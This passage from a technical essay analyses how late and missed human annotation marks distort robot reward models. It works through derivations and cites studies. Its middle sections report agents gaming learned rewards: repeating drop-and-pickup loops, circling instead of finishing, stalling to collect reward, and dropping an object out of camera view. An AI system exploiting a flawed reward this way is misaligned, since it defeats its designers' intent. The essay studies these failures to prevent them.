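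In later experiments, Becker and colleagues found that the benefit was greatest for targets like the planted ones. Feedback alone did not explain the benefit, which seemed to come from making those targets appear more common. A project that mostly planted examples of dropped parts might therefore help its annotators detect drops but do little to help them detect parts that shift out of line. Its measured detection rate would also exceed the rate in ordinary work.

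A project should therefore plant different events depending on whether it wants to measure omissions or prevent them. To measure them, it should plant few events, in roughly their natural proportions. To prevent them, it could plant more of the kinds that annotators tend to miss, then measure the effect on other episodes. The subtlest events are the hardest to stage realistically, so planted events should supplement slow review.

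### Logs and separate passes

Simulators and robots record many events automatically. In the Playhouse, for example, comparing the simulator's record of completed tasks with the annotators' marks would have shown how many completions went unmarked. However, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that scripted tasks take considerable effort to write and that the code that detects their completion is brittle.

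On a real robot, a force sensor might register a screw slipping behind the gripper, out of the cameras' view. But its readings can't show whether picking up a red block follows the instruction, and it may react to a harmless bump. The project should have someone check the events that appear only in the log before adding them to the criterion record. It should also decide whether to include events that the camera doesn't show, since a reward model that takes only video as input cannot learn to recognise them.

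Annotators could also make a separate pass for each kind of event, marking progress the first time and regressions the second. According to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people looking for several targets prioritise the more common or better rewarded ones, and frequency has a stronger effect than reward. This fits Chan and Chan's finding that people detect the rarer of two targets less well when they look for both. A pass for regressions alone would remove the competition from progress events, although regressions would still be rare.

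Separate passes take more time, so they should be compared with an ordinary second pass. Becker and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether a second pass helps. A second reader reduced the effect of rarity in one study but not in another. A project could try both methods on the same reviewed episodes and count how many known events annotators find per hour with each. It should also count false marks, because an annotator who expects regressions may start to see them in harmless pauses.

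### Machine-proposed candidates

Software can also suggest where to look. Zhai and colleagues collected 464,446 progress points for HELP's dataset of 35,230 annotated videos, or about 13 per video. Each point has a signed score, which is negative when the situation is worse than at the start. Annotators place a point wherever the task changes state, including when the robot stalls, loses progress or starts to recover.

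When a dataset includes the robot's movements, HELP's annotation software can propose points. It reads the arm's position and the gripper's state, smooths the data, and calculates velocity and acceleration. It then picks key moments in the motion, refines them by weighing changes in position, rotation and grip, and converts them to times in the video. Annotators can add, remove or move the points.

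These candidates can direct attention to a brief change hard to notice in the video. But they depend on the robot's motion, so they are likely to miss a part that rolls off the table after the arm has stopped. They also can't show whether the robot has picked up the right object. As Zhai and colleagues point out, the same motion can be progress under one instruction and harmful under another.

The larger risk is that annotators accept the candidates and stop looking for other events. Suppose the software proposes all 30 obvious events in the example and 10 of the subtle ones, and both annotators accept every candidate and add none. Each now marks 40 events, an improvement on 34.5. But they agree perfectly, and capture-recapture estimates a total of 40, so neither check would detect any missing events. Both annotators have missed 20 events, slightly more than the 19 they both missed when working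 alone.

Zhai and colleagues don't report a test of whether annotators defer to the proposals. One way to run such a test is to take episodes with reliable criterion records and show the candidates to a random half of the annotators. For some episodes, the project would also remove a few correct candidates and add a few false ones. It could then compare:

- how many events without a candidate each group marks, which shows whether the proposals stop people from searching;
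- how many of the false candidates annotators accept;
- how many subtle events each group finds per hour.

It is safer for annotators to finish their own marks before they see any candidates. Their original record stays independent, so the project can still use it to measure agreement or detection, and annotators can then use the candidates for a second look. *Event2Reward* similarly kept its human and machine annotations separate, and comparing them corrected many machine errors and some human ones.

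In HELP, a video counts as "non-expert" if progress falls at least once between neighbouring points, and 14,345 of the videos meet that definition. If annotators miss the only fall in a video, the video is classified as "expert" instead.

### Reporting detection rates by type of event

Whichever method a project uses to find omissions, it should report the detection rate for each kind of event separately. The 60-event example might produce these results after a slow review:

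| Kind of event | Events in criterion record | A marked | B marked | Both missed | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part picked up or placed (positive) | 22 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Part dropped in plain view (negative) | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Plug pushed fully into socket (positive) | 18 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.19 |
| Part knocked slightly out of line (negative) | 12 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 0.21 |
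| All events | 60 | 35 | 34 | 19 | 0.58 |

Splitting the events only by sign would give detection rates of 0.61 for progress and 0.50 for regression. Those rates would hide the main problem, that annotators miss about four-fifths of the subtle events of either sign. The overall rate of 0.58 also depends on the mix of events. If the next agent produced 45 obvious events and 15 subtle ones, the rate would rise to about 0.76 even if the annotators hadn't improved.

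Categories should describe what happened, as they do here, because "subtle" means different things to different people. How often an event occurs is also worth recording. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport-screening game found 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A single average would have hidden how badly the players did on the rarest items.

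Rates for small categories need a margin of error. Annotator A marked 2 of the 12 parts that shifted out of line, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 48 per cent. Estimating a rate of 20 per cent to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 events, and more if they cluster in a few episodes. If a kind of event doesn't appear in the reviewed sample, the project should leave its rate blank, because a high rate for dropped parts is little evidence of the rate for screws that slip out of sight.

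## What late and missing marks do to the learned reward

If annotators mark 95 per cent of obvious events and 20 per cent of subtle ones, the training data will include both marked and unmarked examples of the same kinds of event. The inter-temporal Bradley-Terry loss from the Playhouse study treats a stretch without marks as evidence that nothing changed, so the learned reward for an event depends partly on how easy it was to notice.

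### Missed events earn less reward

The size of this effect can be derived from the loss, at least in a simplified case. No experiment has tested the predictions below.

Take one positive event with no others nearby, such as a plug going fully into its socket, and compare a moment before it with a moment after it. Let u be the rise in utility that the network learns for the event, and d the detection rate. In a share d of the recordings there is a positive mark between the two moments, and the loss is −ln σ(u). In the rest there is silence, and the loss is Cu². The average loss is

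$$\bar{L}(u) = -d \ln \sigma(u) + (1-d)\,C u^2$$

and it is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$d\,\sigma(-u) = 2(1-d)\,C u$$

The left side is the upward pressure from the marks, and the right side is the pressure from the silences back towards zero. Solving for u gives:

| Detection rate | Learned gain, C = 1 | Learned gain, C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.60 | 3.32 |
| 0.90 | 1.11 | 2.74 |
| 0.60 | 0.32 | 1.44 |
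| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.48 |

When C = 1, an event that annotators notice three times as often as another (0.9 against 0.3) earns eleven times as much reward. When C = 0.1, it earns about four times as much. The obvious events of the previous section earn 26 times as much reward as the subtle ones when C = 1, and 7 times as much when C = 0.1.

The differences grow because the gain depends on the odds of detection, d/(1 − d), rather than on the detection rate d. When u is small, σ(−u) is close to one half, so u is roughly d/(4(1 − d)C). The odds are 9 at a detection rate of 0.9 and 0.43 at a rate of 0.3, a ratio of 21. The ratio of the gains is only 11 because the sigmoid flattens at larger gains.

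If C is zero, silences have no effect. The loss then keeps falling as u grows, whatever the detection rate, so the gain has no best value and its size depends on when training stops and how the network generalises. Contradictory marks would set a limit, which also doesn't depend on the detection rate. If a share q of the marks on an event are positive and the rest negative, the loss is lowest at u = ln(q/(1 − q)), which is 2.94 when 95 per cent are positive. The disadvantage of setting C to zero is that nothing in the loss keeps the utility constant during a pause. The value of C used in Playhouse is unknown, so the size of the effect there is also unknown.

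The derivation assumes that the network cannot predict from the video which events annotators will miss, but it often can. If annotators usually miss a plug insertion when the gripper hides it, the network can learn to assign a normal gain to visible insertions and almost none to hidden ones.

Marks on neighbouring events also affect the utility learned for a missed event. Suppose an annotator misses the plug but marks the next pick-up as positive. A pair of moments, one before both events and one after, then raises their combined utility, so the plug recovers some credit. If the pick-up is marked negative instead, the same kind of pair lowers the plug's utility.

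Detection rates can also change as the agent improves. In an experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), three groups trained a virtual dog whose behaviour in the first two episodes was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. In the final episode, the group that had seen bad behaviour gave more positive feedback than the other two, so people seem to judge behaviour partly against what came before. Earlier studies also found that trainers give less feedback as learning goes on, though fatigue could explain that. If video annotators stop marking pick-ups that have become routine, and the detection rate falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the learned gain falls from 1.11 to 0.32 when C = 1.

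### Rewarding an agent for repeating itself

Omissions do more harm when annotators notice progress more reliably than regression. Suppose they mark 90 per cent of pick-ups but only 30 per cent of drops. The loss treats positive and negative marks symmetrically, so with C = 1 a pick-up adds 1.11 to the utility and a drop subtracts 0.10. The agent therefore gains 1.01 in utility each time it drops a mug and picks it up again.

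Discounting doesn't necessarily prevent this. The Playhouse agent discounted rewards by a factor of 0.96 per step. Suppose an agent can pick up a mug in ten steps and place it on a shelf in ten more, which ends the episode. It could instead drop the mug five steps after each pick-up, take five steps to pick it up again, and continue indefinitely. If annotators mark 90 per cent of pick-ups and placements, the discounted totals are:

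| Share of drops that annotators mark | Place the mug | Keep dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.23 | 0.41 |
| 77% | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 30% | 1.23 | 2.04 |

In this example, the agent does better by never finishing if annotators miss more than about 23 per cent of the drops. This threshold depends on the timing and on C.

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered such loops long before they trained reward models on marks. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

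Klassen's slides include a simpler version. Each step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. A designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, so a step forward now earns 2 and a step back still earns −1. Going forward and back earns a total of 1, and an agent that doesn't discount future rewards can repeat this forever and collect more than the 100 at the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. They assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

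$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. They prove that the best behaviour for the original task is still best after this addition. Any other kind of addition can change it, unless the designer knows more about the task. In the bicycle example, potentials that rise by 3 with each step towards the goal also subtract 3 for each step back. Going forward and back then costs 2, exactly as it did before the designer intervened.

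The Playhouse reward is also a difference between two numbers, U(x_{t+1}) − U(x_t). If the utility depended only on the current state, missed drops could not make a loop profitable. The network would have a single number for the difference between a mug in the hand and a mug on the table, and marks on both pick-ups and drops would affect it. If both events were equally common, that number would settle at 0.32, the value for the average detection rate of 0.6. A pick-up would earn 0.32 and a drop would cost 0.32. Missed drops would make the reward for a pick-up smaller, but dropping the mug would never pay. (The Playhouse formula leaves out γ, but each drop comes before the pick-up that makes up for it, so discounting makes the drop count slightly more.)

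But the Playhouse utility depends on everything the solver has seen and heard so far, which the network keeps in a memory. The rewards still add up to the final utility minus the initial one, but the final utility can be higher after ten pick-ups than after one, even with the mug in the same hand. If the utility rises with each pick-up, the solver can gain reward by repeating it, although the total depends only on the start and end values.

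Removing the memory would cause a different problem, because a camera image doesn't show everything about a scene. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLongR*, a reward model for long robot tasks, describe a robot that has to open a drawer, put an object in and close it. If the robot closes the drawer without putting the object in, the last frame looks the same as a success. A reward model therefore needs to remember whether the object went in. Ideally it would remember that and forget how many attempts the robot made, but the pairwise loss doesn't enforce this distinction.

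There is another difference from the case that Ng and colleagues studied. They add a potential to a reward that already defines the task, whereas in the Playhouse the change in utility is the only learned reward. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why this matters when episodes end. Over an episode of N steps, potentials change the total reward by

$$\gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

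The agent's actions affect the final potential but not the initial one. In Grześ's example, one ending earns 100 and has a potential of 10, while another earns nothing but has a potential of 1,000. The agent prefers the second ending for any discount factor above about 0.1. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops.

That solution makes no sense when utility defines success, because the agent is supposed to reach a state with high utility. Any error in the finished state's utility is then an error in the agent's objective. If annotators mark only 20 per cent of the times a plug goes fully into its socket, the finished appliance has a utility just 0.06 higher than one with a loose plug, so an agent that finds the last push difficult has little reason to learn it.

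### Loops learned from real human feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone found loops of this kind in reward models trained on real people's feedback. They began with records of 46 people who had trained agents by giving reward and punishment, either in Tetris or in "mountain car", where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Forty-five people gave more reward than punishment, and one gave equal amounts of both.

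The researchers then had new agents maximise the reward predicted by models learned from the 19 mountain-car trainers, at various discount factors. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance with no discounting, and 18 did at a discount factor of 0.99. The researchers watched five of the undiscounted agents, and each drove in loops until time ran out. For almost every trainer, agents with the worst performance collected more predicted reward than agents that did better.

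These trainers had taught an agent that considered only immediate reward, and they might have given different feedback to one that planned ahead. In a second experiment, 42 people trained an agent in a small maze while it used the discount factor being tested. Success fell as the agent gave more weight to future reward. Of the 42 resulting reward models, 35 contained at least one loop with a positive total reward, including half of those from people who had given mostly punishment.

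Knox and Stone (2014) later made simple tasks continue after the agent reached the goal. This reduced the problems and sometimes solved them, which supports the explanation that agents had avoided the goal because reaching it ended the reward.

In these experiments, the predicted feedback was the reward. A reward based on differences in utility is less vulnerable, because a steady preference for positive feedback doesn't add reward at every step. The experiments still show that people readily give more positive than negative feedback, which lets agents accumulate reward by repeating a loop, and that agents find these loops.

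### Late marks

A late mark delays the rise in utility. If every mark is two seconds late, the agent receives its reward two seconds after it picks up the mug. Reinforcement learning can partly cope with this because the reward still follows every pick-up. But discounting makes the reward smaller, and the agent's actions during the delay also get some of the credit.

Delays that vary between annotators also weaken the learned reward, because they act like omissions when the compared moments are close together. Suppose every annotator marks the event, but the marks are spread evenly over the two seconds after it. Two moments half a second apart within that period have a mark between them only a quarter of the time, so the effective detection rate is 0.25, and with C = 1 the best gain is 0.08. Over the four half-seconds, the gains add up to 0.32. Moments on either side of the full two seconds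 always have a mark between them, which favors a higher total gain. The trained utility is a compromise between the short and long comparisons, so widely scattered marks can reduce the reward for an event that everyone noticed.

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested delayed feedback in two small simulated worlds, a maze and a taxi that has to collect a passenger. A program stood in for the human observer and gave +1 when the agent moved closer to its target and −1 otherwise. Feedback arrived at once 30 per cent of the time, one step late 60 per cent of the time, and two steps late the remaining 10 per cent. They found that feedback could have an entirely negative effect on existing algorithms that treated it as immediate, since a positive signal for a good move would often be credited to the wrong move after it.

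Their own algorithm spread each piece of feedback over several recent steps. It learned successfully even though it wrongly treated all three delays as equally likely. *Reinforcement Learning based Embodied Agents Modelling Human Users Through Interaction* (2017) found that spreading simulated feedback over time, which it calls smearing, affected what a simulated robot learned.

Agents in these experiments received feedback while they acted. Annotators who can pause and rewind a video should have shorter delays, but they will still mark late if the definition requires it, for example by telling them to wait until the object has stopped moving.

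### A boundary ten seconds late

In protocols like SARM, a late boundary changes the slope of the progress curve on both sides. Suppose a robot flattens a shirt between 10 and 60 seconds and folds it between 60 and 110 seconds. With the shares from the larger SARM dataset, progress should rise from 0.10 to 0.35 during flattening and to 0.90 during folding. If the annotator puts the boundary at 70 seconds instead of 60, the labels become:

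| Time | Boundary at 60 s | Boundary at 70 s | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 s | 0.225 | 0.204 | −0.021 |
| 60 s | 0.350 | 0.308 | −0.042 |
| 70 s | 0.460 | 0.350 | −0.110 |
| 90 s | 0.680 | 0.625 | −0.055 |
| 110 s | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |

Every label between 10 and 110 seconds is too low, by up to 11 percentage points. The slope matters more, because it sets the weights for imitation. In SARM, where gains above 0.01 over 25 frames get full weight, Chen and colleagues set the weight for smaller gains on a straight line, from 0 at two standard deviations below the average gain to 1 at two standard deviations above it. If the average gain is 0.006 and the standard deviation is 0.004, the weights in this example are:

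| Part of the demonstration | Gain and weight, boundary at 60 s | Gain and weight, boundary at 70 s |
|---|---|---|
| Flattening, 10–60 s | 0.0042, weight 0.39 | 0.0035, weight 0.34 |
| Start of folding, 60–70 s | 0.0092, weight 0.70 | 0.0035, weight 0.34 |
| Rest of folding, 70–110 s | 0.0092, weight 0.70 | 0.0115, weight 1.00 |

The first ten seconds of folding get half the weight they should, because the labels treat them as slow flattening. The rest of the folding goes from partial to full weight, although the robot did nothing differently.

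Single marks would cause a larger error under this kind of weighting, which looks less than a second ahead. If a mark comes two seconds after a pick-up, only movements that begin about 1.2 to 2 seconds after the pick-up would be followed by a rise in the score within 25 frames, so the movement that closed the gripper would get no credit.

The weights come from the reward model's predictions, not directly from the labels, so one late boundary among thousands would hardly matter. A delay shared by all annotators would change the predictions, but it might not do much harm. If everyone marks the end of flattening late, the average share for flattening grows and the share for folding shrinks. In an episode with average proportions, progress equals the share of time elapsed with or without the delay, so only episodes with unusual proportions get different labels.

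*SAGE* (2025) provides some evidence that a consistent convention matters more than the exact frame. It describes a robot controller that infers which stage of a task it is in. For a block-sorting task, the researchers trained one version with stages that changed just after the robot placed a block, and another with stages that changed when it began to grasp the next one. Both succeeded in all 20 test episodes, so the test can't show whether one convention was slightly better. The stages also guided the robot's actions instead of defining a reward. Each version used one convention throughout, so the test doesn't show what happens when annotators mix them.

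### When a missed regression counts as progress

The Playhouse agent is penalized too little for a drop that the annotator misses, but in the protocol of Cao and colleagues a missed regression earns credit, because unmarked stretches count as normal progress. In their slipped-screw example, the robot spends about 19 seconds on a detour with a drill. If the whole insertion took 40 seconds and the annotator missed the regression, progress would rise steadily throughout, and the detour would earn almost half of the subtask's credit. A robot that imitates whatever gains progress would then learn to reach for the drill.

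Regressions can also be so rare that a few omissions remove much of the evidence. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) presents two robot datasets with separate labels for errors such as empty grasps and dropped objects:

| | Parcel handling | Bottle scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with a task stage | 584,348 | 699,433 |
| Error intervals | 18 | 400 |
| Frames in error intervals | 461 | 22,002 |
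| Average length of an error | 26 frames | 55 frames |

In parcel handling, error frames are 0.08 per cent of the frames with a task stage, so never predicting a loss of progress would barely raise a model's average error. If annotators had noticed only 30 per cent of the errors, the training data would contain five or six marked errors instead of 18.

### Random errors and shared omissions

More data can average out random errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) simulated an agent that learned from ratings of whole episodes on a scale with several levels. The agent learned more slowly as a larger share of the ratings was replaced with levels chosen at random.

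Slower learning is what one would expect from this kind of noise. If a share ε of ratings is random and m is the middle of the scale, an episode with a true rating f receives on average

$$(1-\varepsilon)f + \varepsilon m$$

The ratings move closer together, but a better episode still has a higher average rating than a worse one. With enough ratings, the agent can rank the episodes correctly.

When annotators miss some kinds of events more often than others, the learned reward can rank robots in the reverse order. Suppose one robot picks up three parts in plain view and assembles nothing, while another picks up one part and pushes a plug fully into its socket. With C = 1 and the detection rates of 0.95 and 0.20, the first robot earns 3 × 1.60 = 4.80 and the second earns 1.60 + 0.06 = 1.66.

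Annotating more episodes does not correct this. If the true detection rate is 0.3, a dataset with 100 examples of the event would usually lead to a learned gain between 0.06 and 0.15. With 10,000 examples, the range narrows to between 0.098 and 0.106, which is still a small fraction of the gain learned for a well-noticed event.

Experiments with missing feedback have mostly tested the easier case, in which the observer is as likely to miss one kind of move as another. For example, Arakawa and colleagues had their simulated observer leave out feedback at random and stop giving it after a certain time. Both made learning harder for earlier algorithms, while theirs coped better. But their agent also received a separate reward for reaching the goal, and the algorithm relied less on human feedback as training went on. An agent whose only reward comes from marks has no second source to correct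 it.

### Evidence from trained agents

The most direct test would be to delete one kind of mark from a dataset, retrain the reward model and see how the agent's behaviour changes. None of the robot and Playhouse studies described here did this, but several provide indirect evidence.

Cao and colleagues kept the reward model the same and changed its labels. They trained RoboMeter, an earlier general-purpose reward model, once with its original kind of progress label and once with labels built from their boundaries and quality intervals. They then scored how consistent its predictions were on two assembly tasks, using two measures where higher is better:

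| Labels | Airplane: Q-Rank | Airplane: DU | Car: Q-Rank | Car: DU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original kind | 63.9 | 59.7 | 76.0 | 49.3 |
| Boundaries and quality intervals | 83.8 | 70.2 | 87.0 | 84.9 |

The improvement shows that labels matter a great deal even when the model doesn't change. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from recording regressions, because the two kinds of label differ in other ways. Cao and colleagues also compared four reward models on 50 new tasks. On the two tasks where they used the models to train robots, those with lower prediction error led to equal or higher success. Four models are a small sample, but the result suggests that errors in predicted progress affect the robots' behaviour.

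The Playhouse model that predicted marks step by step had weaker results than the pairwise model, but these can't be attributed to missing marks alone. Besides learning directly from unmarked steps, the step-by-step model had a different loss and a different output network, which also took the previous annotation as input. It drew each reward (+1, −1 or 0) at random according to its predicted probabilities. These rewards were not differences in utility, so nothing made the rewards for a pick-up and a drop cancel.

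Omissions alone might have favoured the step-by-step model. If it predicts marks accurately, an event with a detection rate of 0.9 receives an average reward of 0.9 and one with a rate of 0.3 receives 0.3. That is a threefold difference, compared with an elevenfold difference under the pairwise loss with C = 1. So either the step-by-step model's weaker results had another cause, or C was small, or both.

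The same study found smaller gains for language than for movement, but this evidence is no clearer. Annotators had to mark every utterance, so they probably missed fewer events in conversation than in movement. Omissions can't have been the main limit on language. The replayed setter also gave the agent fewer chances to practise conversation.

The warning about short-sighted agents in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* comes with no actual case, but a calculation shows how one could arise. Take the robot that has to put the duck down to clear a book off the shelf. Suppose it would pick the duck up again 20 steps later and place it after 30. If annotators notice all three events 90 per cent of the time and C = 1, the discounted total is

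$$1.11 \times (-1 + 0.96^{20} + 0.96^{30}) \approx -0.29$$

so the robot does better by holding on to the duck. Without discounting, the total would be +1.11. In this case, omissions would actually help. If annotators marked the put-down only 30 per cent of the time, it would cost 0.10 instead of 1.11, and finishing the task would pay.

RoboLongR gives evidence of reward errors that appear only once a robot starts to learn from the reward. The reward model trains on successful demonstrations, with labels that rise with elapsed time, so annotators' omissions don't cause these errors. But successful demonstrations contain few examples of skipped steps, much as a dataset with missed regressions contains few examples of failure. During training on new tasks, the system flags any failed attempt whose score ever rose above 0.65. After three flagged attempts in a row on the same task, it adjusts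 the reward model to score all three lower.

Robots succeeded in 31.8 per cent of attempts on 18 simulated tasks with this correction, compared with 28.4 per cent without it. High-scoring failures were therefore common enough to affect learning. The correction is crude because it also lowers the scores for steps the robot did properly before it failed.

The RoboLongR paper also tested whether reward models detect steps in the wrong order, using 180 pairs of recordings in which one had two segments swapped. ReWiND, which learns from elapsed time, scored the correct recording higher in 55 per cent of the pairs, barely better than guessing. RoboLongR, which was trained on shuffled recordings, did so in 90 per cent. ReWiND was slightly more accurate on ordinary successful recordings, so testing only on those would not have revealed the problem.

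RoboLongR also uses its score, rather than the change in score, as the reward at every step, which gives the robot an incentive not to finish. An episode ends when the robot succeeds, with no bonus for success, or after 500 steps. Suppose a robot reaches a score of 0.9 after 100 steps. Finishing on the next step adds at most 0.37 to its discounted total reward, while holding still at 0.9 until the episode ends adds about 32. The team acknowledges that long, unfinished attempts can receive more reward than early successes, and that the correction doesn't remove this incentive.

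The Playhouse agents had some protection against loops and similar exploits because they continued to imitate people throughout training. People rarely pick up and drop a mug over and over, so the imitation objective would penalize an agent for doing this, offsetting the reward it gained. The strength of this protection depends on the relative weight of the two objectives, and an agent trained only on the learned reward would not have it.

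## Training a reward model on imperfect marks

A project that has finished annotating can still limit the harm from late and missing marks by changing how the reward model learns from them. It can allow for delay, change how the loss treats periods without marks, combine several annotators' records, or have some episodes carefully reviewed. These remedies depend on assumptions about the errors annotators make, and most of the evidence comes from tasks other than marking video.

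### Allowing for delay

If annotators are late by a steady amount, the project team can measure the median delay on anchor episodes and move every mark earlier by that much. If the delay varies, the team can instead treat each mark as a range of earlier moments.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, used this idea in TAMER, a method in which a person watches an agent live and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. The agent learns to predict the feedback and takes the action with the highest prediction. In the mountain-car task, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so nobody could respond to one action before the next began. Knox and Stone therefore divided the credit for each key press among recent actions. If f is the probability density of the person's delay, an action that began b seconds before the key press and ended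 a seconds before it receives

$$c = \int_a^b f(x)\,dx$$

They assumed that nobody reacts in less than 0.2 seconds, and for mountain car they treated all delays from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a key press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25 of the credit, and the two before that get 0.375 each.

Nineteen people trained mountain-car agents this way. On average, the agents did better over the first five episodes than two versions of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Knox and Stone didn't test mountain car without the delay model, so the result doesn't show how much the model contributed. The delays they used also come from people reacting live, so a video project has to measure its own delays.

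The same idea applies to the pairwise loss from the Playhouse study. Suppose anchor episodes show that half of marks come within a second of the event, 30 per cent one to two seconds after it, and 20 per cent two to three seconds after. A mark at 12 seconds then has a 0.3 probability of referring to an event between 10 and 11 seconds. The ordinary loss treats the interval between 10 and 11 seconds as having no mark. A corrected loss would count it as having 0.3 of a mark, and would give full weight to any pair of moments that spans 9 to 12 seconds.

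This works if each mark refers to a single event and the delays on anchors resemble those elsewhere. It works less well when events are close together. If a robot drops a mug and picks it up two seconds later, part of the credit for the pick-up can go to the drop.

A simpler remedy is to exclude a band around each mark, for example from three seconds before it to half a second after it, and train only on pairs whose moments both lie outside every band. This requires knowing only the longest likely delay, but it can remove brief slips from training. If an object slips at 10 seconds and the robot catches it at 12, the two bands cover everything from 7 to 12.5 seconds. Any pair that spans them has marks of both signs in between, so it is left out of the loss. If brief slips matter, the project should use the delay model instead.

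### Changing what silence means

TAMER makes no update when the person gives no feedback, because the person may have stopped paying attention or left. Setting C, the weight on silences, to zero in the Playhouse loss is equivalent, but the utility can then drift during pauses.

In the earlier calculation, obvious events earned 7 times as much as subtle ones at C = 0.1. Lowering C to 0.01 would reduce that ratio to about 3, but it would also make the pressure to keep the utility flat ten times weaker.

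It is better to penalize changes only in stretches that someone has reviewed exhaustively. Suppose experts review a tenth of the episodes and add the marks they find, raising detection rates there to 0.99 for obvious events and 0.90 for subtle ones. The loss keeps C = 1 for silences in those episodes and ignores all other silences. The same derivation as before then gives a learned gain of 4.63 for the obvious event and 1.84 for the subtle one, a ratio of 2.5. That ratio is slightly better than with C = 0.01 everywhere, and the total penalty on changes during real pauses is ten times stronger.

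### Positive-unlabelled learning

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier from confirmed examples of one class and an unlabelled pool that mixes both classes. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) applied it to simulated robots. In one version, the positive examples were expert demonstrations and the unlabelled ones were the agent's own attempts. Earlier methods treated all of the agent's attempts as failures, which became less accurate as the agent improved.

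For progress marks, the positives would be short clips around positive marks, and the unlabelled pool would be a random sample of all clips. Write η for the share of the pool that really contains progress. The loss is

$$L = \eta\, R_P^{+} + \max\left(0,\; R_U^{-} - \eta\, R_P^{-}\right)$$

Here $R_P^{+}$ is the average loss from calling the positive clips progress, $R_P^{-}$ is the average loss from calling them no progress, and $R_U^{-}$ is the average loss from calling the unlabelled clips no progress. Some of the unlabelled clips do contain progress, so the formula subtracts their expected contribution, which it estimates from the known positives. The maximum stops the difference from becoming negative, which otherwise leads large networks to overfit. (Xu and Denil allow a little slack below zero.)

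The experiments covered walking, lifting a banana-shaped object and stacking two cubes, with five runs of each. Every method imitated the walker well. On lifting and stacking, the positive-unlabelled version clearly beat the version that treated all the agent's attempts as failures. In a second set of experiments, the classifier learned where a separate reward model was reliable and set the reward to zero elsewhere. Without the classifier, the lifting agent had learned to drop the object while its gripper was out of the camera's view, because the reward model still predicted a high reward.

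The method needs a value for η. On the lifting task, Xu and Denil's classifier labeled everything a failure when η was too low and everything a success when it was too high. The best value was 0.5, but they note that this depends on the task and the number of demonstrations, and that the true value rises as the agent improves. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also used 0.5 throughout. Progress marks would need a much lower value, since most short clips of a five-minute episode contain no progress.

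Missing marks also break the assumption that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. Suppose a batch has 600 clips, 30 with an obvious progress event, 30 with a subtle one and 540 with none, so η is 0.1. A classifier that treats unmarked clips as showing no progress would learn probabilities equal to the detection rates, 0.95 for the obvious events and 0.20 for the subtle ones. The positive-unlabelled loss in effect divides each detection rate by the average rate, 0.575. This raises the probability to 1 for the obvious events but only to 0.35 for the subtle ones. The correction would be complete if every event were equally easy to notice.

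A project could fix this by giving each kind of event its own η, but estimating those values would need a slow review. The resulting probabilities of hidden progress could then be used to weight silent clips in the pairwise loss. A silent clip with a probability of 0.35 would get 65 per cent of the usual penalty.

### When withheld feedback has a meaning

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, take a different approach, in which silence is evidence about what the person thought. Their model has three parameters. The person misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action they consider correct with probability μ₊, and stays silent after one they consider wrong with probability μ₋. The probability of silence is therefore

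$$\Pr(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ + \varepsilon\mu_-$$

$$\Pr(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu_+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu_-$$

For someone who rewards good actions but rarely punishes bad ones, suitable values might be ε = 0.05, μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9. Silence then has a probability of 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after a wrong one. If the action had a 50 per cent chance of being correct beforehand, silence lowers that to 14 per cent. For someone who mostly punishes, the same silence would raise it to 86 per cent, so an algorithm that assumes the wrong habit adjusts its estimate in the wrong direction.

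In two studies, volunteers taught a cartoon dog to chase away rats that came from 12 positions. They mostly rewarded the dog in 125 of 227 sessions, used both reward and punishment in 93, and mostly punished it in only six. The researchers had recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training groups, where rewarding without punishing is common. Paid online workers typically used both.

The first study compared an algorithm based on this model with two that averaged feedback as numbers. The dog learned the whole task in 53 per cent of sessions with the new algorithm and in 17 and 19 per cent with the other two. However, the new algorithm assumed that μ₊ and μ₋ were equal, so it learned nothing from silence, and something else must explain its advantage. The numerical algorithms performed almost equally well whether they ignored silence or counted it as zero.

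The second study is a better test. A version that inferred each person's habits to interpret their silences learned the whole task in significantly fewer steps than the version that ignored silence. Only 26 people completed training, and most of them mainly gave rewards, a habit that favours the method.

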